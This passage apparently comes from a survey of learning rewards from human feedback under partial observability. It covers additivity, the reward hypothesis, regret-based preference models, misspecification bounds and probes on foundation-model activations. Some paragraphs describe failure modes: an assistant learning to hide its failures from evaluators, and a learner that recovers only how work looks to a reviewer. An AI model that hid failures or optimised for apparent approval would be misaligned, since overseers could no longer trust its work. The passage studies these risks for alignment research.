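Lang and colleagues give another example in which additivity reveals the values of two states that look identical. We can picture a robot that leaves the evaluator's view for one step or two, and is either in the kitchen or in the workshop. After a one-step absence, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that it was in the kitchen. After a two-step absence, they think the two rooms are equally likely. Let x and y be the rewards for each step in the kitchen and the workshop. If the ratings are 2 and 7, then

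0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.5 · 2x + 0.5 · 2y = 7

and so x is 1 and y is 6. Without additivity, two steps in the kitchen needn't be worth twice as much as one, so there are four unknown returns and still only two ratings.

### What a person's preferences must be like

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. If it were true without conditions, an observer could always assume additivity. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences it fits. They consider a person's preferences between gambles whose outcomes are whole histories, and begin with four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

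- *Completeness*: the person prefers one of any two gambles or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

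A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a return function G whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. Nothing so far makes G additive. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the histories. The return of t followed by a history h is then

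G(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · G(h)

With γ fixed at 1, we can test the client's preferences with two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives a careful success and tails a sloppy failure. In the second, heads gives a careful failure and tails a sloppy success. Careful work, sloppy work, success and failure each have a probability of one half in both gambles, so a client with an additive return finds the gambles equally good. A client who thinks that luck doesn't make up for sloppy work may prefer the first. With t at 1, the expected return is 7 for the first gamble and 5 for the second.

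The conclusion of Bowling and colleagues' theorem is weaker than the additivity that Lang and colleagues assume, because it lets γ differ from step to step. Success could then count for less after sloppy work than after careful work. The five axioms would rule out a negative t, but any t of 0 or more would fit the client's three ratings. To get t = 3, the observer also has to assume that γ is the same for both ways of working.

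Assuming that returns add up over states is more reasonable for some goals than for others. A taxi company might well treat the fuel cost of each kilometre as independent of the kilometres before it. But people seem more likely to consider what came before when they judge a success, an apology or a joke.

### Goals that no sum of rewards expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (2021)*, by David Abel and colleagues, proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function if rewards depend only on the current state and action. In one example, an agent has to take different actions in two states, but either action can go with either state. A similar case is a night guard who should be hard to predict. Patrolling left then right, or right then left, is worth 1, and going the same way twice is worth 0. Together, the two alternating patrols contain each possible first move and each possible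 second move once, and so do the two repetitive patrols. An additive return would therefore give both pairs the same total, but the alternating pair is worth 2 and the repetitive pair is worth 0.

A return function defined on whole trajectories can express the guard's goal directly. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward function can express a given task, and construct one if it can. But these algorithms start from a task that somebody has already specified, so we still have to find out what the person wants.

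Other goals violate the first four axioms, and dropping additivity doesn't help with those. Suppose a firm wants as much output as possible with at most half an accident per job on average. A risky method produces 10 units and one accident, and a safe method produces 4 units and no accidents. The firm prefers the safe method to the risky one. But flipping a coin to choose between them gives 7 units and half an accident on average, which the firm prefers to always using the safe method. This violates independence, so no return function for single jobs represents what the firm wants. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages can violate continuity too.

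A goal that penalises risk can require an agent to remember past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 point at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If the goal penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first reward, and a reward for single steps never makes such memory necessary. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by including the first reward in the state.

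That produces the right behaviour here, but it isn't a general solution, because penalising variance can also violate independence. For example, someone who scores options by their average minus three times the variance prefers a certain 2 points to a certain 1, but prefers a coin flip between 1 and 0 to a coin flip between 2 and 0.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) also consider modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is always being able to return to where it started. Whether a trajectory meets this goal depends on routes that the agent never took. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that expressing a goal as a reward function also requires completeness. Somebody who can't rank justice against mercy, and doesn't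 find them equally good either, violates completeness, so no return function of any kind can represent their preferences.

### Putting the past into the state

Every return becomes additive if rewards can depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as how much that step changes the return of the history so far, so the rewards add up to the final return. The observer can also make the return additive by including the history in the state.

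This requires many more states. The computer with ten yes-or-no facts would need a separate state for every possible past, instead of 1,024 states. A summary of the past is often enough. The observer of the client needs to remember only whether the work was sloppy, which at most doubles the number of states.

But even this small addition removes the information that additivity supplied. "Success after careful work" and "success after sloppy work" are now different states with separate rewards, so we can't infer anything about sloppy jobs from the ratings of careful ones, and t is undetermined again. Lang and colleagues prove a general version. If we can list the trajectories so that each contains a state found in none of the earlier ones, we can go down the list and set the reward of each new state to whatever makes that trajectory's total correct. Every return function is therefore additive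 in such an environment, so assuming additivity rules none of them out.

The CUDA example stayed ambiguous for the same reason, since success with error messages on and success with them off were separate states. How much an observer can infer by assuming additivity therefore depends on how the observer has divided the world into states. The assumption is informative when the states are coarse, but it may be false, and making the states detailed enough for it to be true may also make it useless.

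### Choosing the longer pain

People's choices can look non-additive even for something as simple as physical pain. In an experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, but then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When they later had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one.

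The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one, plus some more. Suppose each half-minute at 14°C has a discomfort of 8 and the final, warmer half-minute has 6. The totals are 16 for the short trial and 22 for the long one, so anyone who minimised total discomfort would choose the short trial. Kahneman and colleagues found that later judgments depend mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and very little on duration. The average of those two moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one.

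At least three explanations fit these choices. People may care how an experience ends, in which case the return isn't additive and an assistant acting for them should choose the long trial. They may want as little total pain as possible but misremember how much there was. Their return would then be additive, but their belief about the trajectory would be wrong, and the assistant should choose the short trial. Or they may remember both trials accurately but compare them by average discomfort, which is 8 for the short trial and about 7.3 for the long one, even though on reflection they would care about the total.

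The choice between the two trials doesn't distinguish these explanations, but other choices could. If people switch to the short trial when they see a record of their pain at each moment just before choosing, bad memory is the likely cause. If two trials are equally long, total and average pain rank them the same way, so any remaining preference for a better ending can't come from averaging. Kahneman later called choosing the longer trial a mistake. He may well be right, but that is a judgment about what people ought to count that the experiment alone doesn't establish.

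False or incomplete beliefs can also make additive values look non-additive in the NumPy example. With the original values, the log with only Python in it has a rating of 3.5, and the log with Python and a failure has a rating of 0. A failure therefore seems to lower the rating by 3.5 points after Python is installed, but by only 1 before. Lang and colleagues note that the apparent return G_obs need not be additive even if G is. An observer with good independent reasons to believe that the values are additive could treat this mismatch as a sign that the evaluator wasn't seeing everything.

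### Judging a clip by what could follow

The usual model in machine learning scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it. *FLoRA (2025)*, a method for adapting a robot's learned rewards to new human preferences, uses this rule. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

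Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point at each time step and gains 10 when it reaches its destination. It starts four steps away. In one clip, it drives three steps towards the destination, and in another it stays where it is for three time steps. The rewards in each clip add up to −3, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random, but most of us would prefer the first.

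If nothing random happens, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return still available from a position. V is 6 at the start. The van in the first clip ends one step from the destination, where V is 9, so its regret is 6 − (−3 + 9) = 0. The van in the second clip ends where it began, so its regret is 6 − (−3 + 6) = 3. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simulated delivery task and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did.

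A person who judges by regret can have perfectly additive values. Their score for a clip isn't the sum of those rewards, because it also depends on where the clip begins and ends. It is, however, the sum of a different set of rewards, since we can add the change in V to the reward for each transition:

−regret = Σ (r + V(next) − V(current))

This is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An observer who fits a sum of transition rewards to these choices can therefore learn the right behaviour even if the inferred rewards are wrong. This works less well if the observer allows only one reward for each state, or if the person is wrong about what could follow the clip.

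Showing people whole trajectories avoids some of this trouble. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* notes that Knox and colleagues' models agree when full trajectories share a start state and an end state and nothing random happens. In the formula for regret, V(start) and V(end) are then the same for both trajectories and cancel, leaving only the difference in rewards. But a choice between two long trajectories reveals less about which moments made the difference, so it is harder to infer rewards for single steps.

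### Learning returns from whole trajectories

If the person sees enough for their choices to determine G, it still has to be learned from a realistic number of comparisons. One way is to have somebody choose a few features of whole trajectories and then learn a weight for each, as *CRED (2026)* does. Its formula doesn't require the features to be sums over states. For example, two weights can describe someone who judges pain by its worst and last moments, if the features are the discomfort at those moments. *CRED* reduces the number of comparisons needed by sampling weights that fit the answers so far, generating trajectories that suit those weights, and designing environments in which the trajectories reveal more.

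If a goal has known stages, an observer can specify what the reward function needs to remember. A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and gives rewards accordingly. For a robot that should fetch coffee and then deliver it, the machine might have three states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and delivered. The reward for entering the office depends on the machine's state. The learner has at most three times as many states to handle as before, far fewer than if it needed a separate state for every possible history.

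*RLAF (2025)* uses such an automaton in place of human evaluators. The automaton compares two stretches of behaviour by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how far it is from the next one, and the learner fits a reward function to these preferences. The paper proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward function is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. It also reports that the method often outperforms reward machines in grid worlds and continuous tasks. The method needs no human comparisons, but only because somebody has already written the goal into the automaton. The results show that a learner can recover a non-additive goal from comparisons, but they do not test whether people's comparisons are regular enough.

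The memory can also be learned. Joseph Early and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as *multiple-instance learning*, in which a whole collection has one label and the learner has to work out how each member contributed to it. Here the collection is a trajectory, its members are the states, and the label is the return. Their networks keep a running summary of what has happened and use it to give each step a reward. The agent needs this summary too. If a key makes a treasure valuable, the agent has to know whether it has picked up the key to decide where to go next. The labels in these experiments were numerical returns from a simulated scorer, which contain much more information than a person's choices.

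*Preference Transformer* (2023), by Changyeon Kim and colleagues, uses human choices to train a network that gives each step a reward that depends on the steps before it, then weights the steps by their apparent importance to the choice. With between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons for each simulated robot task, agents trained this way generally did better than agents trained with a separate reward for each state. This advantage may have come from the training method rather than from evaluators' judgments depending on the past, because Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh (2023) reported competitive results with a simpler method that doesn't use rewards with memory.

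The largest-scale example comes from language models. To train InstructGPT at OpenAI, Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, then used the rankings to train a reward model that gives each whole response a single score. The score doesn't have to be a sum over words, so one bad sentence can give an otherwise good answer a low score. The reward model could learn to score responses from a tiny fraction of all possible ones because it started from a language model that already represented a great deal about text.

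Scoring the steps separately doesn't make a return additive either. Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to math problems. They scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct, so one step judged likely to be wrong could give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts solved 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% when the scoring model was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum and leave the ranking of solutions unchanged, but it could change the ranking of gambles between solutions.

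More flexible models don't help with the client who never sees how sloppy jobs turn out. A learner that has a separate number for every kind of job, and is set to favor small numbers when several answers fit, will give sloppy success and sloppy failure a return of 5 each, while a learner that assumes additivity will give them 8 and 2. Both predict the client's ratings perfectly, and more ratings of the same kind could not show which is right. An agent trained by the first learner would get no extra return for making a sloppy job succeed.

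## Where could a usable model of a person's beliefs come from, and how accurate must it be?

To account for a reviewer's beliefs about a program, an observer has to estimate them numerically. The reviewer may have thought the program was 40% likely to work, while the observer estimates 42%. How much harm this error does depends on what other feedback the observer has.

### How errors about beliefs become errors about values

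The reviewer who values a working program at 9 and a broken one at −1 gave one program a 90% chance of working and another 40%, and rated them 8 and 3. An observer who mistakes the 40% for 42% divides the 5-point difference in ratings by a probability difference of 0.48 instead of 0.50. The observer therefore infers that a working program is worth about 10.4 more than a broken one, when the true difference is 10.

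Now suppose the reviewer's beliefs were 90% and 88%, so that the ratings were 8 and 7.8. If the observer puts the second belief at 86%, again 2 points off, the inferred difference is 0.2/0.04 = 5, half the true figure. If the observer puts it at 92%, the inferred difference is 0.2/(−0.02) = −10, and the reviewer seems to prefer broken programs.

Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues covers the general case. Suppose feedback leaves no ambiguity, and the observer uses a belief matrix that differs from the true B by an error of size at most ρ. The observer knows the person's expected returns B·G and picks the return function G̃ that comes closest to reproducing them under the wrong beliefs. If ρ is small enough, then

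‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(1/σ², ‖B‖)

The double bars measure size, and Q is a polynomial of degree five. The number σ is the smallest change in expected returns that a change of size 1 in an additive return function can produce. If σ is close to zero, some large change in the person's values would barely affect their feedback, and the guarantee becomes very weak. For example, 1/σ² is about 4.5 for beliefs of 90% and 40%, but about 4,000 for beliefs of 90% and 88%.

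The condition that ρ is small enough also matters. In the second example, an observer who moves the estimate from 88% to 90% can no longer tell the two programs apart, and one who moves it further infers the opposite preference.

A bound on the error in G also limits how much expected return the learner can lose. If its estimate of every policy's expected return is off by at most δ, it may overrate the policy it chooses by up to δ and underrate the best one by up to δ, so the chosen policy's expected return is at most 2δ below the best policy's.

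The theorem doesn't establish how small ρ must be in a real case, and it gives no guarantee when there is ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a learner with a perfect belief matrix could still choose the wrong policy. The theorem also assumes that the observer has worked out B·G correctly from the person's choices, which requires the right choice rule.

### Errors in the choice rule

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens to reward inference when the choice rule is wrong. In their setup, an observer watches someone act and picks the rewards that make those actions most likely under an assumed model of the person.

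Their first result is discouraging and applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can describe a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward parameters the observer infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

This works by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If the data contain a steering angle of 12.3 degrees, a very narrow spike in probability at 12.3 barely changes how the person steers overall, but it can completely change which rewards best explain that choice. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, since they would have to favour 12.3 degrees while avoiding 12.2 and 12.4.

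Their second result is more hopeful, but it needs an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them towards vanilla. The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) · D

where D is the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations they meet. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the rewards move away from their best values. For a given c, halving the error in the model halves the bound.

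The bound can still be very loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β at 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all the gaps that the observer considers possible. If all the gaps are close to zero, c is about 1/4 and the factor 2/c is about 8. If gaps can reach 10, the factor is about 44,000. Someone with a gap of 10 chooses almost exactly like someone with a gap of 11, so a tiny mistake about their choice probabilities can accompany a large mistake about their values, as it did with beliefs of 90% and 88%.

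Hong and colleagues tested several simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and also used demonstrations from real people. In these tests, small errors in the assumed model of the person didn't produce large errors in the inferred rewards. But they acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate their assumption. They also don't guarantee how well an agent would perform in a new environment, because some environments amplify small disagreements about rewards.

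Larger errors in the model do more damage. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming that the person followed the Boltzmann rule harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they can see no other. An observer who assumes unlimited foresight concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

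### Two ways to measure a mistake

By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two lists of reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes this distance huge without changing which policies are better. Conversely, a set of tiny rewards lies very close to its exact opposite, although the two rank all policies in reverse order. Their measure first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then rescales both reward functions to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank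 all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

For example, suppose β is 1 and someone values clip A 0.02 more than clip B, so they pick A 50.5% of the time. If B is on the right, a slight habit of picking whatever is on the right could lower this to 49.5%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit would then infer that B is better by 0.02. The estimate is off by only 0.04, but the inferred preference is backwards. This hardly matters for one clip, but if 0.02 is the value of one unit of something and an agent could have made 10,000 units, the agent will avoid making any and forgo 200 in value.

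Theorem 5.4 is compatible with all this because the error from misjudging a person's beliefs shrinks along with the values, whereas a habit shifts choices by about the same amount however small the values are, and so can outweigh them. Suppose the first reviewer valued a working program only 0.02 more than a broken one. The ratings would then differ by 0.01, and an observer who mistook 40% for 42% would infer a difference in value of 0.01/0.48, or about 0.0208, which is still about 4% too high and still has the right sign.

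The results also answer different questions. Lang and colleagues change one part of an otherwise correct model. Skalse and Abate ask which departures from an assumed model are harmless, and find that many small ones are not. If feedback is varied enough, a slightly wrong belief matrix is therefore less risky for an observer than a slightly wrong choice rule, though a real observer will probably have both.

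### Substitute models

An observer may not need the person's own features. Lang and Forré describe when a substitute model built from different features leads to exactly the right returns.

They say that a substitute *covers* the true model if it can represent every set of values the person might have. That means that for each list of weights the true model allows, some weights in the substitute give every trajectory the same return and every observation the same rating. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a covering model is good enough if it is also complete, meaning that feedback leaves no ambiguity in it.

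Because the substitute covers the true model, at least one list of its weights produces both the person's ratings and the true returns. The substitute is also complete, so any other list that fits the ratings produces the same returns. The learner can therefore get the true returns from any list that fits the ratings.

Suppose the code reviewer thinks only about vulnerabilities in general and gives each one a weight of −5. The learner separately counts leaked passwords and unchecked inputs, which together make up all the vulnerabilities. Giving both features a weight of −5 reproduces the reviewer's values, so the learner's model covers the reviewer's, even though the reviewer has never made this distinction.

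The learner needs more feedback because its model is more detailed. Suppose the reviewer has noticed leaked passwords but never an unchecked input. This is enough to find the weight of a vulnerability in the reviewer's own model, but in the learner's model the weight of an unchecked input could still be anything. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. The learner can remove the extra ambiguity by showing the reviewer an unchecked input that they will notice, or by assuming that unchecked inputs and leaked passwords have equal weight. The learner in the hand and button example relied on an assumption of this kind. It tracked all 16 states, while the evaluator cared only about where the hand was relative to the button.

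To get from the learner's features to the reviewer's, we add the two counts. This is a simple *linear translation*, in which each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the substitute's. Lang and Forré's Theorem 3.5 shows that a substitute with unrestricted weights covers the true model if a single linear translation Ψ satisfies

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory

Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation

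Here λ̂ and ε̂ are the substitute's true and believed feature strengths. Ψ must exist, but the learner doesn't have to know it, because fitting the ratings finds suitable weights directly.

The second equation is harder to satisfy. Suppose the vulnerability that the reviewer missed in Program 5 is an unchecked input. The substitute must then give unchecked inputs a true strength of 1 and a believed strength of 0. If both strengths are 1, the substitute represents the reviewer as knowing something they didn't, and their good rating again looks like indifference to vulnerabilities.

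These theorems also require the translation to be exact. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work, and Theorem 5.4 doesn't provide one because it concerns beliefs over trajectories. There is no published bound yet on how wrong the returns might be when a substitute is only nearly right.

### Learning beliefs from what people do

One source of a belief model is the person's own behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) takes this approach, modelling people who act sensibly given a mistaken idea of how the world responds to them. Hong and colleagues report that explicitly learning a person's mistaken idea made the inferred rewards more accurate.

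For instance, someone new to a robot arm might push the lever expecting the arm to move 10 cm and reach a cup, but the arm moves 15 cm and stops at a knife. An observer that assumes they understand the arm infers that they wanted the knife. If the observer has first watched them aim at known targets and overshoot by 50%, it can work out that they were aiming at the cup.

Knowing the targets matters because many combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour. The method also works better for people who act than for people who judge, because an operator who moves an arm a hundred times leaves a long record of what they expected to happen, while an evaluator who watches a video and clicks once leaves almost none.

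*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a computer can infer beliefs from a longer record. Its model, LaBToM, infers a player's beliefs from their moves in the maze game with keys, doors and gems. This time some keys are hidden in boxes, so the player has to guess where to look.

Like the observer of Alice and Beth, LaBToM uses Bayes' rule to weigh possible explanations of the player's actions. Each explanation combines a goal, a starting belief about the boxes and an actual arrangement of keys, and LaBToM considers every combination. It assumes that the player rules out possibilities as they open boxes. If the player walks past box 1 to open box 3, LaBToM assigns a higher probability to their having expected a key in box 3.

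LaBToM separately uses a language model to translate English sentences about the player into statements about probabilities. In this translation, "believes" means a probability of at least 75%, "might" at least 20% and "must" at least 95%. LaBToM can score a sentence such as "the player thinks there might be a red key in box 2" by how well it fits the inferred beliefs.

The researchers first had people write such sentences, and then recruited 198 others to rate how likely a selection of them were in 20 scenarios. LaBToM's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings. They removed parts of the model to see what mattered:

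| Model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM without planning towards subgoals such as keys | 0.40 |
| LaBToM assuming the player knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its best prompt | 0.23 |

The third row shows how badly an observer can do by assuming people have accurate beliefs. The last two rows are about models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

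These numbers measure agreement between LaBToM and human onlookers. The researchers designed the player's routes, so there was no real player whose beliefs they could check. They also fitted the probability thresholds to the same human ratings, although they report that the full model still did better than its reduced versions when they deliberately gave it poor parameters.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't scale readily to large sets of beliefs. They represent a starting belief by distributing three equal portions of probability among the possible arrangements of keys. Ten arrangements give 220 such beliefs. Our computer with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, and that many arrangements would give about 180 million beliefs. LaBToM would have to combine each of them with every goal and every actual state.

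An observer of evaluators may find the translation step more useful than the inference. An evaluator who says a program "might" have hidden an error gives the observer a rough probability without filling in a table. But Ying and colleagues note that the thresholds for such words probably shift with context, and the wording of a question can also change people's beliefs.

### Borrowing the features of a foundation model

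Lang and Forré propose to get both the features and the beliefs from *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language models. When such a model reads a text, the activity of its internal neurons forms a long list of numbers. Lang and Forré treat these numbers as feature strengths. The method has four steps:

1. Feed the model what the person saw, adapted so that its internal activity reflects the person's understanding. This gives ε̂(o).
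2. Fit one weight to each neuron so that the weighted sum predicts the person's ratings. Researchers call such a set of weights a *linear probe*.
3. Feed an unadapted model the whole trajectory, which gives λ̂(ξ), and apply the same weights. The result is the estimated return.
4. Train an agent to maximise this return.

We can follow the first three steps with two neurons. Suppose the first neuron's activity equals the number of vulnerabilities plus the program's validity, and the second's equals validity alone. The reviewer notices the vulnerability in Program 1 but not the one in Program 5:

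| | First neuron | Second neuron | Rating or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, as the reviewer saw it | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Program 5, as the reviewer saw it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Program 5, as it is | 2 | 1 | ? |

The two ratings imply weights of −5 and 7. For the last row, these give −5 × 2 + 7 × 1 = −3, the true return of Program 5. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know what either neuron stood for or to tell the learner that vulnerabilities exist.

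The method also doesn't require storing a table of every trajectory's feature strengths, which would be far too large. The learner calculates only the rows it needs.

In return, it requires a model capable enough to contain all of the person's features. If a person cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, the model's activity must contain the correct answer somewhere, even for proofs that no human can check. Lang and Forré accept this requirement because they have future, more powerful systems in mind.

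The probe also needs a lot of varied feedback. If a model has 4,096 neurons that can vary independently, the learner needs ratings of at least 4,096 suitably varied observations. With fewer ratings, many sets of weights fit the data, and the learner has to use another rule to choose among them, such as preferring small weights. Choices can reveal even less than ratings, because the total activity of a model's neurons isn't constant.

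### Three ways to imitate an evaluator

Lang and Forré regard the first step as the most speculative. They suggest three ways to make a model's internal activity match what a person believes.

The simplest approach is the one they suggest for cases where the person's view is obstructed. It uses the same model throughout but fits the probe only to what the person saw. They recommend this for early research, in settings where a cleverer reader couldn't recover the missing information.

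But a model's estimate can differ from a person's even when both lack the same information. In the CUDA example with r at 1, stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with only drivers hides a failure. They rate the log 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. A model that has read many such logs might put the chance at 60%. If the learner uses 60% as the evaluator's estimate and already has the right value for stopping, it solves 0.4 × 1 + 0.6h = 0.4 for h, the value of a hidden failure, and gets 0. Since a visible failure is worth −4, the assistant will learn to hide its failures.

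The second option is to prompt the model to think about the input as a typical human evaluator would, or to train it further to do so. Models can often imitate people in what they write, but the probe reads internal activity, which may not change to match. Lang and Forré point to research on lie detectors for language models, in which a probe can sometimes detect whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Similarly, a model playing a reviewer who missed a vulnerability may still represent the vulnerability internally.

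A worse possibility is that the model represents both facts separately, with one neuron for "there is a vulnerability" and another for "the reviewer notices a vulnerability". A weight of −5 on the second neuron and 0 on the first would fit all the reviewer's ratings perfectly. But when the learner scores a whole trajectory with a vulnerability that the reviewer would miss, the second neuron doesn't activate and the program gets no penalty. The learner has recovered only how good the program looks to the reviewer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), where a system trained to answer questions about what it knows learns to give the answers a human would believe.

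The third option is to use an earlier version of the model, saved partway through training, in the hope that it will have the same blind spots as the evaluator. It will be less capable, but its weaknesses may not be human ones. It could spot an obscure vulnerability because it has seen many code samples containing it, yet miss a contradiction that any reviewer would notice. Features can also move between neurons as training continues, so weights fitted to the early version might mean something else in the final one. In that case, the single translation Ψ would no longer exist.

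### What the evidence supports

The proposal's central assumption is that models represent human concepts linearly. Lang and Forré cite a good deal of supporting work, particularly on *sparse autoencoders*. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a long list, and people can interpret many of the features. The translation into features is almost linear, except that the usual design sets weak or negative results to zero after the linear step.

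Later results have favored linear probes over sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found that probes built on sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. These results are mildly encouraging for Lang and Forré, whose proposal needs only the probe. However, the probes in these studies learned from correct labels, while the proposed probe would have to learn from a mistaken person's ratings and then work on a different kind of input.

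Some concepts aren't single directions either. Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A weighted sum of a day's coordinates on that circle can't pick out one day. If the circle is centred on zero and the sum peaks at 1 on Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday get about 0.62. The sum therefore can't capture the preferences of someone who needs a delivery on Wednesday and has no use for it on Thursday, although the model may also represent the days in some other way.

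The main evidence for the claim that models can imitate the internal workings of human thinking is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) made by training a language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than most specialised psychological models did. Lang and Forré mention an earlier report of this work because Centaur's internal activity also helped to predict the brain activity of people doing the same tasks.

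Critics doubt that this makes Centaur humanlike. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that it predicted the next choice well when given a real person's earlier choices, but behaved differently from people when generating whole sequences by itself. The memory result is a particular problem here because a stand-in for an evaluator has to forget and overlook the same things the evaluator does. Predicting brain activity also does not show that a feature disappears from the model whenever a person fails to notice it.

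Lang and Forré didn't test their proposal, but they suggest two ways to start. Researchers could use simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs they know exactly, and compare the inferred returns with the true ones. Researchers could also train a sparse autoencoder on the unadapted model, apply it to the version that imitates a person, and check whether the features that people miss have disappeared.

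With real people, judgments made with full information can serve as a check. Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgments based on partial views with a few laborious ones based on complete views. Suppose a team inspects 100 programs thoroughly and finds 20 with vulnerabilities that ordinary reviewers missed. If informed reviewers rate those 20 around −3 and the probe rates them around 2, the probe has learned to predict approval. The team can find this out only for programs that someone can inspect thoroughly, but the proposal is meant for programs that nobody can.
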